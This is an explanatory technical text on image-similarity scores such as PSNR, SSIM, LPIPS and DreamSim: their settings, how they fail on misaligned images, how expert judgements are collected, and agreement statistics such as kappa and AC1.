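PSNR, SSIM and VIF are hand-designed formulas. A deep-feature distance instead uses a neural network already trained for another task, usually classifying photographs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, the best-known deep-feature distance.

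The program feeds both images through the network and records the activations in several layers, or five if the network is AlexNet. Each layer's activations form a grid, with one number per channel at each position. Each channel detects some kind of pattern, typically edges and colours in early layers and larger, more complex arrangements in later ones.

The program then scales each list to a length of 1. Activations of 3 and 4 in two channels become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do activations of 6 and 8. The score compares these scaled lists:

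LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

Here l is a layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of its grid, and p is a position in the grid. The scaled activations at p are aₗₚ for the reference and bₗₚ for the altered image. LPIPS multiplies each channel's difference by that channel's weight in wₗ (⊙), squares the results and adds them up (‖ ‖²), then averages over positions and adds up the layers. A higher LPIPS means the images are less alike, whereas a higher PSNR, SSIM or VIF means they are more alike.

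Zhang and colleagues set the weights by fitting them to people's choices between altered patches. The version based on a larger network, VGG, has 1,472 weights. The network stays fixed, so the fitting can only change how much each existing detector counts.

Because of the scaling, LPIPS depends more on which patterns are present than on how strongly they appear. If an alteration halved every activation at a position, that position would add nothing to the distance. Averaging over positions dilutes small faults, as in SSIM. A pattern that no channel responds to also has no effect on the score. The networks were trained on everyday photographs, so they may lack a good detector for a hairline crack in porcelain or a faint lesion.

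Published ranges for LPIPS differ. Dohmen and colleagues list it as running from 0 to 1, while *Deep Image Prior for photoacoustic tomography can mitigate limited-view artifacts* (2026) gives it no upper limit. The formula does have a maximum, because the scaled lists can only be so far apart, but that maximum depends on the learned weights and need not be 1.

### Images that do not line up

All four scores compare the two images position by position. If an image of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes that alternate between pixel values of 50 and 150 is moved one pixel sideways, no viewer would see a difference. But every pixel is off by 100, so PSNR drops to 8.1 dB. Light and dark have swapped places, so SSIM is about −0.98. VIF would be near 0, indicating that almost all the information is lost, because the shifted stripes no longer follow the reference with a positive gain.

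Real photographs have fewer such patterns, but edges and fine textures are affected in the same way. Wang and colleagues assume that the two images are aligned. Dohmen and colleagues advise aligning scans from different machines or times before computing any reference score. If a patient lay slightly differently for the MRI and the CT, a synthetic CT made from the MRI can be accurate and still score badly against the real CT.

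LPIPS also compares images position by position, but it is somewhat more tolerant of misalignment because each position in its later layers covers a large part of the image. Complex-wavelet SSIM is designed to disregard small shifts and rotations, and DISTS, which is related to LPIPS, gives more weight to whether textures match than to exactly where their details fall. This tolerance is a drawback when position matters, as it does when aiming a radiation beam.

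For images generated from scratch, the tester has to choose a stand-in reference, and the choice affects the score. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Generation Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Boehm and Dey, 2026) compares each synthetic microscope image of a computer chip with the real image it most resembles. Multi-scale SSIM averaged 0.587 over all 3,976 synthetic images and 0.985 over the closest 1%, so reporting only the higher figure would greatly overstate how closely the full set resembles real images.

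### Settings that change the number

Setting the data range L incorrectly causes the largest errors, particularly with scans. Photographs usually have 8-bit values, but MR scanners typically store 16-bit values, and Dohmen and colleagues point out that the same tissue can have different values on different machines. If a scan uses values from 0 to 2,000 in a format that allows up to 65,535, setting L to 65,535 instead of 2,000 raises PSNR by 30 dB without any change to the images.

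The effect on SSIM is worse, because the constants in its formula grow with L until they outweigh the image's statistics. Two patches of unrelated texture with the same mean, each with a standard deviation of 200, have an SSIM of 0.04 if L is 2,000 and 0.98 if L is 65,535.

Default settings make it easy to use the wrong data range, L. Dohmen and colleagues report that the Python library scikit-image assumes a range of 2 for images stored as decimals, whereas torchmetrics calculates the range from the two images. Doubling L adds 6 dB to any PSNR. VIF has a similar problem with its visual noise parameter, which Sheikh and Bovik tuned by hand. They write that it should ideally depend on the data range, so an image rescaled to run from 0 to 1 needs a different value.

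*Normalisation*, rescaling pixel values before the comparison, can remove a difference or create one. If a tester rescales each image separately so that its darkest pixel is 0 and its brightest is 1, the added 10 in the earlier example disappears and PSNR becomes infinite. But a single bright speck that doubles the brightest value in one image creates differences, because the rescaling squeezes the rest of that image into half the range.

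Many medical researchers instead subtract the image's average and divide by its standard deviation. This makes some values negative, which SSIM's luminance term was not designed to handle. If a patch averages 0.1 in the reference and −0.1 in the synthetic scan, and L is 6, the luminance term is about −0.7. That is close to its lower limit of −1, even though the two patches differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

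SSIM programs also differ in the windows they use. The video program FFmpeg uses equally weighted 8-by-8 windows and moves them four pixels at a time, while several others use the weighted 11-by-11 window. The guide by Venkataramanan and colleagues lists an 11-by-11 default for scikit-image, but *Image Thresholding* (2026) and *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026) both give 7 by 7. According to *DSSIM* (2022), a user has to change two options in scikit-image to match the original SSIM calculation.

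*DSSIM* also warns that omitting windows at the border, as the original does, can give pixels near the edge less influence. Some programs shrink large images first because the recommended procedure reduces the shorter side to 256 pixels. In a photograph 2,000 pixels high, this would shrink a two-pixel-wide crack to about a quarter of a pixel, and it would nearly disappear from both images.

The PSNR reported for the same images can vary with how it is computed. *LIC-Audit* (2026) examined the test programs behind published image-compression results and found that some round pixels to 8 bits before computing PSNR and others do not. A PSNR for several images can be either the average of their individual PSNRs or one PSNR computed from their average MSE. For two images with MSEs of 10 and 1,000, the first method gives 28.1 dB and the second gives 21.1 dB.

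An LPIPS score depends on which network computes it, so scores from the AlexNet and VGG versions are not interchangeable. Dohmen and colleagues use the AlexNet version for scoring and describe the VGG version as more suitable for training other networks. Both networks expect pixel values from −1 to 1 and three colour channels, so users of greyscale scans have to rescale the values and copy the single channel into all three. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) lists image size and the exact set of trained weights as other factors that alter the result.

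A useful report of a score therefore includes its settings. The photoacoustic paper is a good model because it gives the source of the data range, the SSIM constants and window type, and the network and input range for LPIPS.

### What the 30-to-50 dB rule rests on

Many people treat a PSNR of 30 to 50 dB as satisfactory. That is the typical range for 8-bit images and video after compression, and nobody derived it by asking which images were still fit for a purpose. Typical values for 16-bit data are 60 to 80 dB, and engineers have accepted about 20 to 25 dB for images sent over wireless links.

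The upper end, 50 dB, is close to the finest difference that an 8-bit image can store, since PSNR is 48.1 dB when every pixel is off by one level. The 30 dB threshold has no comparable explanation. Adding 10 to every pixel of the photograph gives 28.1 dB, which fails, but adding 8 gives 30.1 dB, which passes. An image of a million pixels would also pass at 30.1 dB if a 100-by-100 area, large enough to cover a cracked insulator, changed by 80 levels and everything else stayed the same.

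Viewers' ratings do not support a single cut-off either. In Sheikh and Bovik's data, pictures that people rated as good had PSNRs from about 40 to 50 dB, depending on the kind of damage. That span is roughly a quarter of the whole range of scores, and 30 dB is well below it. Wang and colleagues show two compressed photographs and judge the one with the lower PSNR (motorbikes, 33.5 dB) to look better than the other (caps, 34.6 dB). A rule such as "above 30 dB" has to work across different photographs and kinds of damage, but they note that scores which work well for one photograph and one kind of damage become much less reliable when these vary.

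Boehm and Dey's synthetic microscope images had an average PSNR of only 19 dB against the nearest real image. Five blinded experts viewed fifteen real and fifteen synthetic images in mixed order, and none consistently identified the synthetic ones. The low PSNR was expected because a new image of a similar structure will not match an existing one pixel for pixel. The experts judged realism, but testing validity would have required checking whether an engineer could still measure the structures or find the defects.

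## Collecting expert judgements and measuring agreement with them

To find out whether SSIM could replace a power-line inspector, researchers need inspectors to judge some of the same images that SSIM scores. The same metric can look good or bad depending on how researchers collect these judgements and compare them with its scores.

### Five ways to ask

The most direct method is to have people label each image valid or invalid. Ghobari and colleagues gave two labellers about three hours of training and a written list of grounds for rejection, such as missing parts of the equipment, heavy blur, extreme colours or invented objects. The labellers saw each altered image beside its original. Experts at SmartInside AI then reviewed only the images the labellers had passed, so they spent no time on obvious flaws, and rejected any that had lost or gained a defect. These labels match the decision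 a filter has to make, but they don't distinguish an image that barely passes from a perfect one.

In timed forced choice, a person sees an image briefly and must pick an answer from a fixed list. The time limit, which was 200 milliseconds in Hu and colleagues' car experiment, keeps people from working out what a degraded picture might show. This method suits questions about recognising ordinary objects, but it would be a poor test for an inspector looking for a hairline crack, who would normally zoom in.

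Ratings, usually from 1 to 5, record how good or bad an expert judges an image to be. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) describes two versions, in which the rater sees the altered image either alone or with its reference. The choice matters for validity because a rater who sees only the altered image can't notice that an insulator has disappeared. Raters also need to know what each number means. In *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024), which concerns MR scans spoiled by patient movement, 5 meant a scan without artifacts and 1 a scan useless for diagnosis. *Phantom studies in medical imaging (PSMI)*, a guide to such experiments, recommends defining every step of the scale, not just the ends.

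Raters asked whether an image is valid may instead judge something easier, such as its quality. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) analysed ratings by 25 people who scored AI-generated images separately for quality and for authenticity, meaning how natural the image seemed. The average ratings for quality and authenticity had a correlation of 0.84, and some of the neural networks that learned to predict authenticity were mainly predicting quality. An image-similarity score could similarly match validity ratings by measuring sharpness.

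In ranking, raters see two images and choose the better one instead of scoring each, and software then uses their choices to give each image a quality value. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) explains the usual method, which assumes that the share of people who prefer one image depends only on the gap between the two values, and searches for the values that make the raters' choices most likely. Choosing between two images is quicker than picking a category for each, and people notice smaller differences this way, according to *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024).

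Whether ranking is more reliable than rating is less settled. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, six observers judged the same abdominal CT scans both ways. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.785 with pairwise choices and 0.665 with 1-to-5 ratings, though the confidence intervals overlap. In its review of earlier work, *CurmElo* notes that forced choice has proved less biased than rating scales in psychological testing, but also less reliable. Ranking also takes many comparisons. Twelve versions of one scan make 66 pairs, so *Combined influence of quantum iterative reconstruction level and kernel sharpness* needed 660 choices to cover ten legs. Ranking's main weakness for deciding validity is that it gives only an order. Raters could rank ten images of whited-out power lines from best to worst even though all ten were useless.

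The last method is to ask experts whether each image is real or synthetic, which tests only realism. *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography* also tested whether radiologists could read generated X-rays as accurately as real ones, which is much closer to testing validity. Five radiologists from three hospitals sorted 103 chest X-rays into real and generated. In two separate tasks, they also named the finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung mass, first in a set of real X-rays and then in generated ones.

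### Who judges, and what they know beforehand

For some questions the public are the right judges. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, collected local ratings of how safe streets in northern England feel to pedestrians. Other questions need trained raters, whose experience varies. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest including raters with a range of experience, because such a group represents the eventual readers of the images better than a panel of top specialists does. For one common measure of agreement, they pass on a rule of thumb of at least three raters and 30 varied images.

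When raters disagree, researchers can average the ratings, take a majority vote, let the raters discuss the image or drop it. Geijer and colleagues point out that discussion tends to favour the most experienced rater. Ghobari and colleagues dropped the images on which their two labellers disagreed, about 13% of the set. These were probably the borderline cases, so any score will look somewhat better on the remaining images than it would in daily use.

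Blinding means hiding from raters anything that could reveal the answer, such as which generator made an image or what score it received. Raters can still see the original, which they need to check that a defect has survived.

Raters' expectations also affect tests of real against synthetic images, because a radiologist who suspects that most of the images are fake will call more of them fake. *Evaluating the performance of generative adversarial network-synthesized periapical images* told its two radiologists that half of the 100 dental X-rays were real. *Synthesizing realistic high-resolution retina image by style-based generative adversarial network* did not tell its 40 ophthalmologists the proportion.

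A rater's habit of favouring one answer can greatly distort the result. In *MAGAN*, two radiologists each judged 50 real and 50 synthetic liver scans. One called nearly everything real, including 84% of the real scans and 88% of the synthetic ones. This radiologist therefore correctly identified only 12% of the synthetic scans, but that is weak evidence that the generator worked well. The other correctly identified 74% of the real scans and 64% of the synthetic ones, and so could partly tell them apart.

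For this reason, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, propose testing whether raters answer "real" equally often for real and synthetic images. Their results show that this test needs care. Five specialists judged 66% of the real liver scans in one set and 20% of the synthetic ones to be real, yet the test found no significant difference (p = 0.42). The specialists' realism ratings for the same scans did differ clearly. *Enhanced Magnetic Resonance Image Synthesis with Contrast-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks* uses a different remedy, showing the expert six images at once and requiring them to mark exactly three as synthetic.

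How a study selects its images can determine its result. The dental study chose its synthetic X-rays from those that seemed real at first glance. *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* used whatever the generator produced, so its results better reflect the generator's typical output.

The order in which raters see the images matters because raters learn and get tired. In the retina study, every ophthalmologist saw the images in the same order to keep conditions equal, but then fatigue affects the same images for everyone. Using a different random order for each rater spreads the fatigue across the images. Different versions of one patient's scan should also be shown well apart, or the rater may remember the diagnosis from the clearest version.

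### Eight biologists and 280 organoid images

Brémond-Martin, Simon-Chane and colleagues (2023), in *Brain organoid data synthesis and evaluation*, followed most of these precautions and then compared the experts' judgements with similarity scores. Brain organoids are small pieces of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to study brain development. The team had only 40 microscope photographs of organoids, so they generated 240 more, 40 with each of six versions of a generator, each trained with a different error measure.

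The judges were eight biologists from one laboratory with experience in growing nerve cells and in microscopy. Each worked alone through all 280 images in a new random order and pressed a button to label each image real or generated. The software hid the source of each image from the biologists and the researchers, and it recorded how long each answer took. Each group of 40 images received 320 verdicts.

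| Images | Verdicts of "real", out of 320 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope photographs | 297 | 93% |
| Generator trained with perceptual Wasserstein loss | 197 | 62% |
| Wasserstein loss | 134 | 42% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 79 | 25% |
| Binary cross-entropy with L1 term | 77 | 24% |
| Poisson loss | 74 | 23% |
| Least-squares loss | 39 | 12% |

Even the best version of the generated images fell 31 percentage points short of the photographs, so the counts don't support the abstract's description of the generated images as seeming as natural as the originals. The biologists also differed widely. Five of them took more than 100 of the 280 images for real and three took fewer than 80, and only about 15 synthetic images convinced all eight. They rejected some genuine photographs because of a microscope artifact that the generator had learned to copy.

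A generated organoid has no original, so Brémond-Martin and colleagues compared each one with all 40 photographs and averaged the results. No single score correlated with the biologists' verdicts. For the most convincing version of the generator, SSIM averaged 0.63 both for the images that biologists took for real and for those they recognised as synthetic. Elsewhere the paper gives that version an average of 0.50, the lowest of the six versions, so its SSIM ranking is unclear.

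The researchers then tried all 63 combinations of six measures. Combinations that included a measure of blur came closest to the experts' verdicts, and the researchers suggest that such a combination might one day replace them. However, with 63 combinations and only seven groups of images, a few would fit well by luck, and the researchers did not test the best ones on new images.

They also tested the synthetic images by using them to train a program to outline organoids. When the training set contained only photographs and their flipped, rotated or cropped copies, the program's outlines overlapped with hand-drawn ones by 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Replacing some of the copies with synthetic images lowered this score to between 0.59 and 0.67 if six or fewer of the eight experts had accepted them, and raised it to 0.82 if all eight had. Unanimous approval therefore seems to have been a useful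 filter, but the gain over ordinary copies was small. Using fewer synthetic images may also have helped, since the unanimous set held only 14, against 33 in the set that no expert had accepted.

### Agreement that could be luck

Two raters can agree on most images without showing that either can recognise a bad one. Suppose raters A and B check 100 images. Both accept the same 90, A alone accepts five of the rest, and B alone accepts the other five. They agree on 90% of the images but never reject the same one.

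Cohen's kappa, the most widely used measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random but kept their usual rates. A and B each accept 95 of the 100 images, so the chance that they both accept or both reject an image is pₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

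Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement, pₑ, differently. With two labels, pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of images that the raters accept. Here pₑ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

The same answers therefore look worthless by kappa and excellent by AC1 because so few of the images are invalid. If A and B had both accepted 45 images, both rejected 45 and disagreed on ten as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80.

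The same conflict occurs in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether they assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Nearly all assigned them to individuals. Observed agreement was 0.842, kappa 0.042 and AC1 0.881. The confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, which covers every value kappa can take.

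Zec and colleagues' conclusion that AC1 might always be the better choice goes too far for checking images. A and B never rejected the same image, so if their job was to find bad ones, their ratings give no evidence that they can. Kappa would alert readers to this problem, while an AC1 of 0.89 could hide it. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting two or more measures, and the simplest addition is the four counts (90, 5, 5 and 0).

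*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that terms such as "substantial", for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80, come from a scale whose inventors acknowledged that it was arbitrary. Ghobari and colleagues' labellers reached 0.69, which is in that range. Geijer and colleagues warn against applying the scale to AC1 and against comparing kappas between studies, because kappa depends heavily on how common each label is.

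For 1-to-5 ratings, researchers use weighted kappa or Gwet's AC2, which treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Correlation can't replace these measures, because two experts' ratings can correlate perfectly without ever matching, as when one always rates a point below the other.

### Disagreement among raters limits every score

An average rating depends on both the image and the experts who rated it, so another panel would give somewhat different averages. No score computed from the image can predict this variation between panels, which limits how strongly a score can correlate with the ratings. The highest correlation a score could reach is called the noise ceiling.

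Re Depaolini and Hasson estimated the reliability of the averaged ratings from the 25 people who rated authenticity. They split the raters at random into groups of 12 and 13, averaged each group's ratings for every image and computed the correlation between the two sets of averages. The correlation over 20 such splits was 0.50. Because half a panel is less reliable than a whole one, they applied the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.67 for all 25 raters. The square root of that, about 0.82, is the ceiling on the correlation a model could be expected to reach with these ratings. Their best networks reached about 0.63, which is fairly good when the maximum is 0.82 rather than 1.

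Collecting more ratings per image raises the ceiling on how closely a score can agree with the raters. Parkinson and colleagues collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street images, about seven per image, and got a ceiling of 0.737. On their data, the ceiling would be about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Their software reached only 0.262, so most of its shortfall from perfect agreement comes from the software rather than the raters.

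People often mistake the agreement between two individual raters for the limit on how well a similarity score can match expert judgement. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a perfect similarity score could correlate at 0.71 with either rater and 0.82 with their average, because averaging cancels some of the noise. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes this point about software that grades essays, and adds that the gap widens as raters become noisier.

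In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images without knowing which experimental condition each came from. Weighted kappa averaged 0.531 between pairs of graders. An automatic judge reached 0.729 against their majority verdict, higher than any two graders reached with each other. This does not show that the judge is better than people in general, since it was compared only with these four, and the kappa would not reveal a fault that all four overlooked.

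### Comparing a score with the judgements

A similarity score and an expert rating have different units, so researchers usually ask whether they rise and fall together. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points in a plot of score against rating follow a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only how well the score and the rating agree on the order of the images. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

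If four images have mean squared errors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and expert ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the Spearman correlation is −1 because the rating falls each time the error grows. The Pearson correlation is only −0.82 because the error grows far faster than the ratings fall. Converting the errors to PSNR, which is logarithmic, changes Pearson to 1.0 even though the images are the same. Spearman is therefore the safer choice for comparing scores, although words such as "strong" are still imprecise. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* sets the cutoff for a strong correlation at 0.7 in its text but highlights values above 0.6 in a chart.

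Ratings often flatten at both ends, because a picture can't get worse than useless or better than perfect. Many researchers therefore fit an S-shaped logistic curve:

rating = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

Here s is the score, a and b are the lowest and highest ratings on the curve, m is the score at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The closer the ratings lie to the curve, the better the score predicts them. Fitting the curve doesn't change the Spearman correlation, because a rising curve preserves order. The curve can, however, convert a score into an expected rating. Researchers should test it on images they did not use to fit it, or they will overestimate how well it predicts ratings.

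If people gave valid/invalid labels, the natural way to compare a similarity score with them is to pick an acceptance threshold and count errors. *Precision* is the share of accepted images that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid images that the check accepts. When precision is low, engineers investigate false alarms, and when recall is low, the check discards good tests. Moving the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other.

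### Mixing different kinds of change

The correlation between similarity scores and expert ratings can reverse when researchers pool images altered in different ways, such as noisy images and images with an object removed.

| Change | SSIM | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.40 | 2 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 3 |
| Noise | 0.60 | 4 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 5 |
| Object removed | 0.92 | 1 |
| Object removed | 0.94 | 1 |
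| Object removed | 0.96 | 2 |
| Object removed | 0.98 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation between SSIM and the expert ratings is 1.0 among the noisy images and 0.89 among those with a missing object, where it falls short of 1 only because of tied ratings. Over all eight images it is −0.41, because SSIM scores every image with a missing object above every noisy one, while the experts mostly rate the noisy images higher.

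A single threshold has the same problem. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as valid, accepting every image that scores above 0.80 would admit all four images with a missing object and neither of the valid ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would admit both valid images, but four of the six accepted images would still be invalid. Separate thresholds for the two types of alteration would work, provided the tester knows how each image was altered.

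Pooling different types of change can also make a useless score look good. Suppose four badly blurred images have SSIMs of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 and ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 1, and four slightly brightened ones have SSIMs of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 and ratings of 4, 5, 5 and 4. The Spearman correlation is zero within each type and 0.78 overall. The score has only separated heavy blur from slight brightening, a difference the tester already knew. A published correlation for a mixed collection should be accompanied by the correlation for each type of change.

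Ratings may not be comparable across types of damage. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes how viewers rated LIVE, a widely used collection of damaged photographs, in seven sessions with one type of damage in each. This made the task easier, but the scale differed between sessions, so the same rating may mean different things for blur and noise.

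### Ratings that hardly vary and images that are mostly valid

A similarity score can't correlate with expert ratings that don't vary. Pryde, Rioux and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists' diagnostic confidence*, found almost no correlation for any score when radiologists looked for acute strokes, because the radiologists stayed confident however degraded the scans were. This shows that a falling score was no reason to reject those scans, but not that the score ranks images wrongly.

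Raters also look unreliable when the images are similar in quality, because small differences in taste then outweigh the differences between images. In the CT comparison, agreement on the 1-to-5 scale was 0.665 when the scans varied widely in quality and 0.276 when they varied little.

One remedy is to choose images that cover the whole range. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* drew equal numbers of images at each level of the automatic score instead of sampling at random, and later reweighted the results. Without reweighting, the correlation in a deliberately spread-out sample will be higher than in an ordinary batch.

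Valid/invalid labels pose a corresponding problem when most images belong to one class. Suppose 90 of 100 images are valid. A check that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the ten invalid images. A check that rejects eight of the invalid images and ten of the valid ones is only 88% accurate. Accuracy alone would therefore favour the check that filters nothing, as it would have in Riccio and Tonella's comparison of software with people.

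Accuracy should therefore be reported with the share of valid images. Ghobari and colleagues tested their method on two collections, in which 54.2% and 80.7% of the images were valid. An accuracy of 90% would be a large improvement over accepting every image in the first collection, but a modest one in the second.

Precision also depends on the proportion of invalid images. The check that rejects eight of ten invalid images has a precision of 98% on the 100 images above, because it accepts 80 valid images and two invalid ones. If half of the images were invalid and the check made errors at the same rates, its precision would drop to about 82%. A tester who switches to a cruder image generator that produces more invalid images should therefore expect lower precision, even with the same score and threshold.

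## How closely scores follow ordinary viewers

Most of the evidence that similarity scores agree with people comes from paid members of the public judging everyday photographs. Researchers can recruit thousands of these viewers, who can judge competently whether a compressed holiday photo still looks like the original.

### Choosing the closer patch

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2018, when they introduced LPIPS. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a 64-by-64-pixel square of a photograph and two damaged versions of it, and took about three seconds to choose the version closer to the original. The researchers used such small squares, which seldom show a whole scene, to keep attention on blur, noise and colour rather than on what the picture depicted.

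Some of the damage came from 20 standard operations, such as blurring, shifting and JPEG compression, applied alone or in pairs. Some came from 96 small neural networks that leave flaws typical of such software. The rest came from real programs that sharpen photographs, remove blur from video, colour black-and-white pictures or fill in missing video frames. Viewers made about 484,000 of these choices. In a separate, smaller experiment, people said whether two patches were the same.

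Five people judged each test example, and a score received credit equal to the share of them who agreed with it. If four people chose version A and one chose B, a score that favoured A received 0.8. The researchers measured human consistency as the chance that two answers drawn at random from the same split would match, which is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, in this example. For this split, a score that matched the majority would receive 0.8, which is higher than the human figure.

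| Agreement with viewers | Standard damage | Neural-network damage | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another viewer | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| Squared error | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet features, not fitted to viewers | 70.6% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |

Guessing would agree with viewers 50% of the time. Another viewer agreed 73.9% of the time, LPIPS 69.8% and squared error 63.2%, so LPIPS closes about 83% of the gap between guessing and another viewer, and squared error about 55%. SSIM did no better than squared error overall, and did clearly worse on coloured-in photographs (58.1% against 63.5%), perhaps because many SSIM programs ignore colour.

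Most of the gain came from the networks themselves. Three networks trained only to name objects in photographs reached 67.0% to 68.9% before the researchers fitted anything to viewers' choices, and fitting the weights added one or two points. Networks trained without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, reached up to 68.4%. A network with random weights reached only 64.3%, so the agreement seems to come from learning about images in general.

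Training a network more closely on viewers' judgements did not always improve its agreement with them. When the researchers retrained all of AlexNet on the judgements, its agreement with viewers rose from 78.7% to 80.6% on artificial damage but fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real programs, because the retrained network had learned something specific to the damage in its training set.

Researchers still use these patches to test new networks. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one network that differed only in the balance between learning to name objects and learning to model what images look like. Copies that learned a mixture of the two agreed with viewers better than those at either extreme. The paper reports human consistency as 83%, which is the figure for the artificial damage alone. Anyone comparing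 results on this data should check which test sets they cover.

### Pose, layout and content

Two photographs of a dog can differ in every patch and still look alike because the dog is in the same pose. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for this kind of likeness. For each set, the image generator Stable Diffusion made three pictures from the same prompt, "an image of a" followed by a category. The pictures differed in pose, viewpoint, or the number or shape of objects, and viewers chose which of two was more like the third.

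The researchers wanted judgements that people make almost automatically and that everybody shares. They started with 100,000 sets and collected votes over ten rounds, dropping a set as soon as one viewer disagreed with the others. This left about 20,000 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes. Because viewers agreed on every remaining set, a perfect similarity score would reach 100%, so percentages from this test cannot be compared with those from the patches.

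PSNR and SSIM agreed with viewers on 57% of these sets, little better than guessing. LPIPS reached 70.7%, and DISTS, a related score that is more tolerant of texture differences, reached 86.0%. DINO, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs, reached 90.1% without being fitted to viewers' choices. DreamSim, which combines the features of three large networks and adjusts under 1% of their parameters to fit those choices, reached 96.2%.

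It also did fairly well on older collections of damaged photographs, as measured by rank correlation with viewers' average quality ratings.

| Score | TID2013 | KADID-10k |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SSIM | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LPIPS | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DreamSim | 0.81 | 0.87 |

FSIM, a hand-designed score like SSIM, beat both learned scores on TID2013. On Zhang and colleagues' patches, it barely beat squared error, at 63.8%. They attribute the difference to shifts and warps, which their patches include and which scores of this type do not handle well. A tester whose alterations don't move anything in the image may therefore gain little from using a neural network instead.

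### Whether learned scores hold up on new material

In *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested scores on seven kinds of task drawn from 25 datasets, including choosing the sharper picture, finding the odd one out of three and matching pictures to captions. Scores tuned for one task, such as DreamSim, did poorly on other tasks, sometimes worse than CLIP, a general network trained to match pictures with captions. A model that the researchers tuned on several tasks at once did better on average but still had trouble with tasks it had not been tuned on. Similarly, Fu and colleagues had found that tuning on their pictures lowered agreement with people about which kinds of object are alike.

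Wang, Nitzan and colleagues ran the most informative recent test in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026). They argue that two pictures often have no single degree of similarity, because they can match in colour but differ in pose. They generated about 24,000 sets of three images and collected over a million votes from workers on which image was the odd one out in a named respect, such as the lighting or a cat's pose. Two workers gave the same answer 67.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

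LPIPS agreed with workers 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%. These rates are low partly because the researchers varied the pictures so that one might be odd in its lighting and another in its background, while a score that returns one number per pair always gives the same odd one out. Their own score, TPIPS, takes a written description of which aspect to compare, and agreed with workers 64.7% of the time.

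They then collected judgements on the output of 17 programs that TPIPS had not been trained on. Workers chose which of two outputs was closer to a reference in a named respect, so chance agreement is 50%. Two workers agreed about 89% of the time overall.

| Agreement with viewers | Rebuilt views of a scene | Edited photographs | People placed in new backgrounds | 3D models from one photo | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
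| LPIPS | 96.9% | 62.2% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| DreamSim | 96.6% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 75.8% | 72.9% |
| TPIPS | 96.6% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% |

In the first column, the programs rebuild a scene and render it from the same camera position as a real photograph. The two images line up, and LPIPS is as good as anything newer. The edited photographs are more like the snowy insulator. For each one, the researchers listed the feature that the instruction should change and six to ten that should stay the same, and workers judged each feature separately. LPIPS reached only 62%. The researchers had removed pairs in which workers preferred the same picture in every respect. Those pairs are the easiest for a single-number score, but they are also the ones where a tester least needs help.

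### Asking a chatbot which picture is closer

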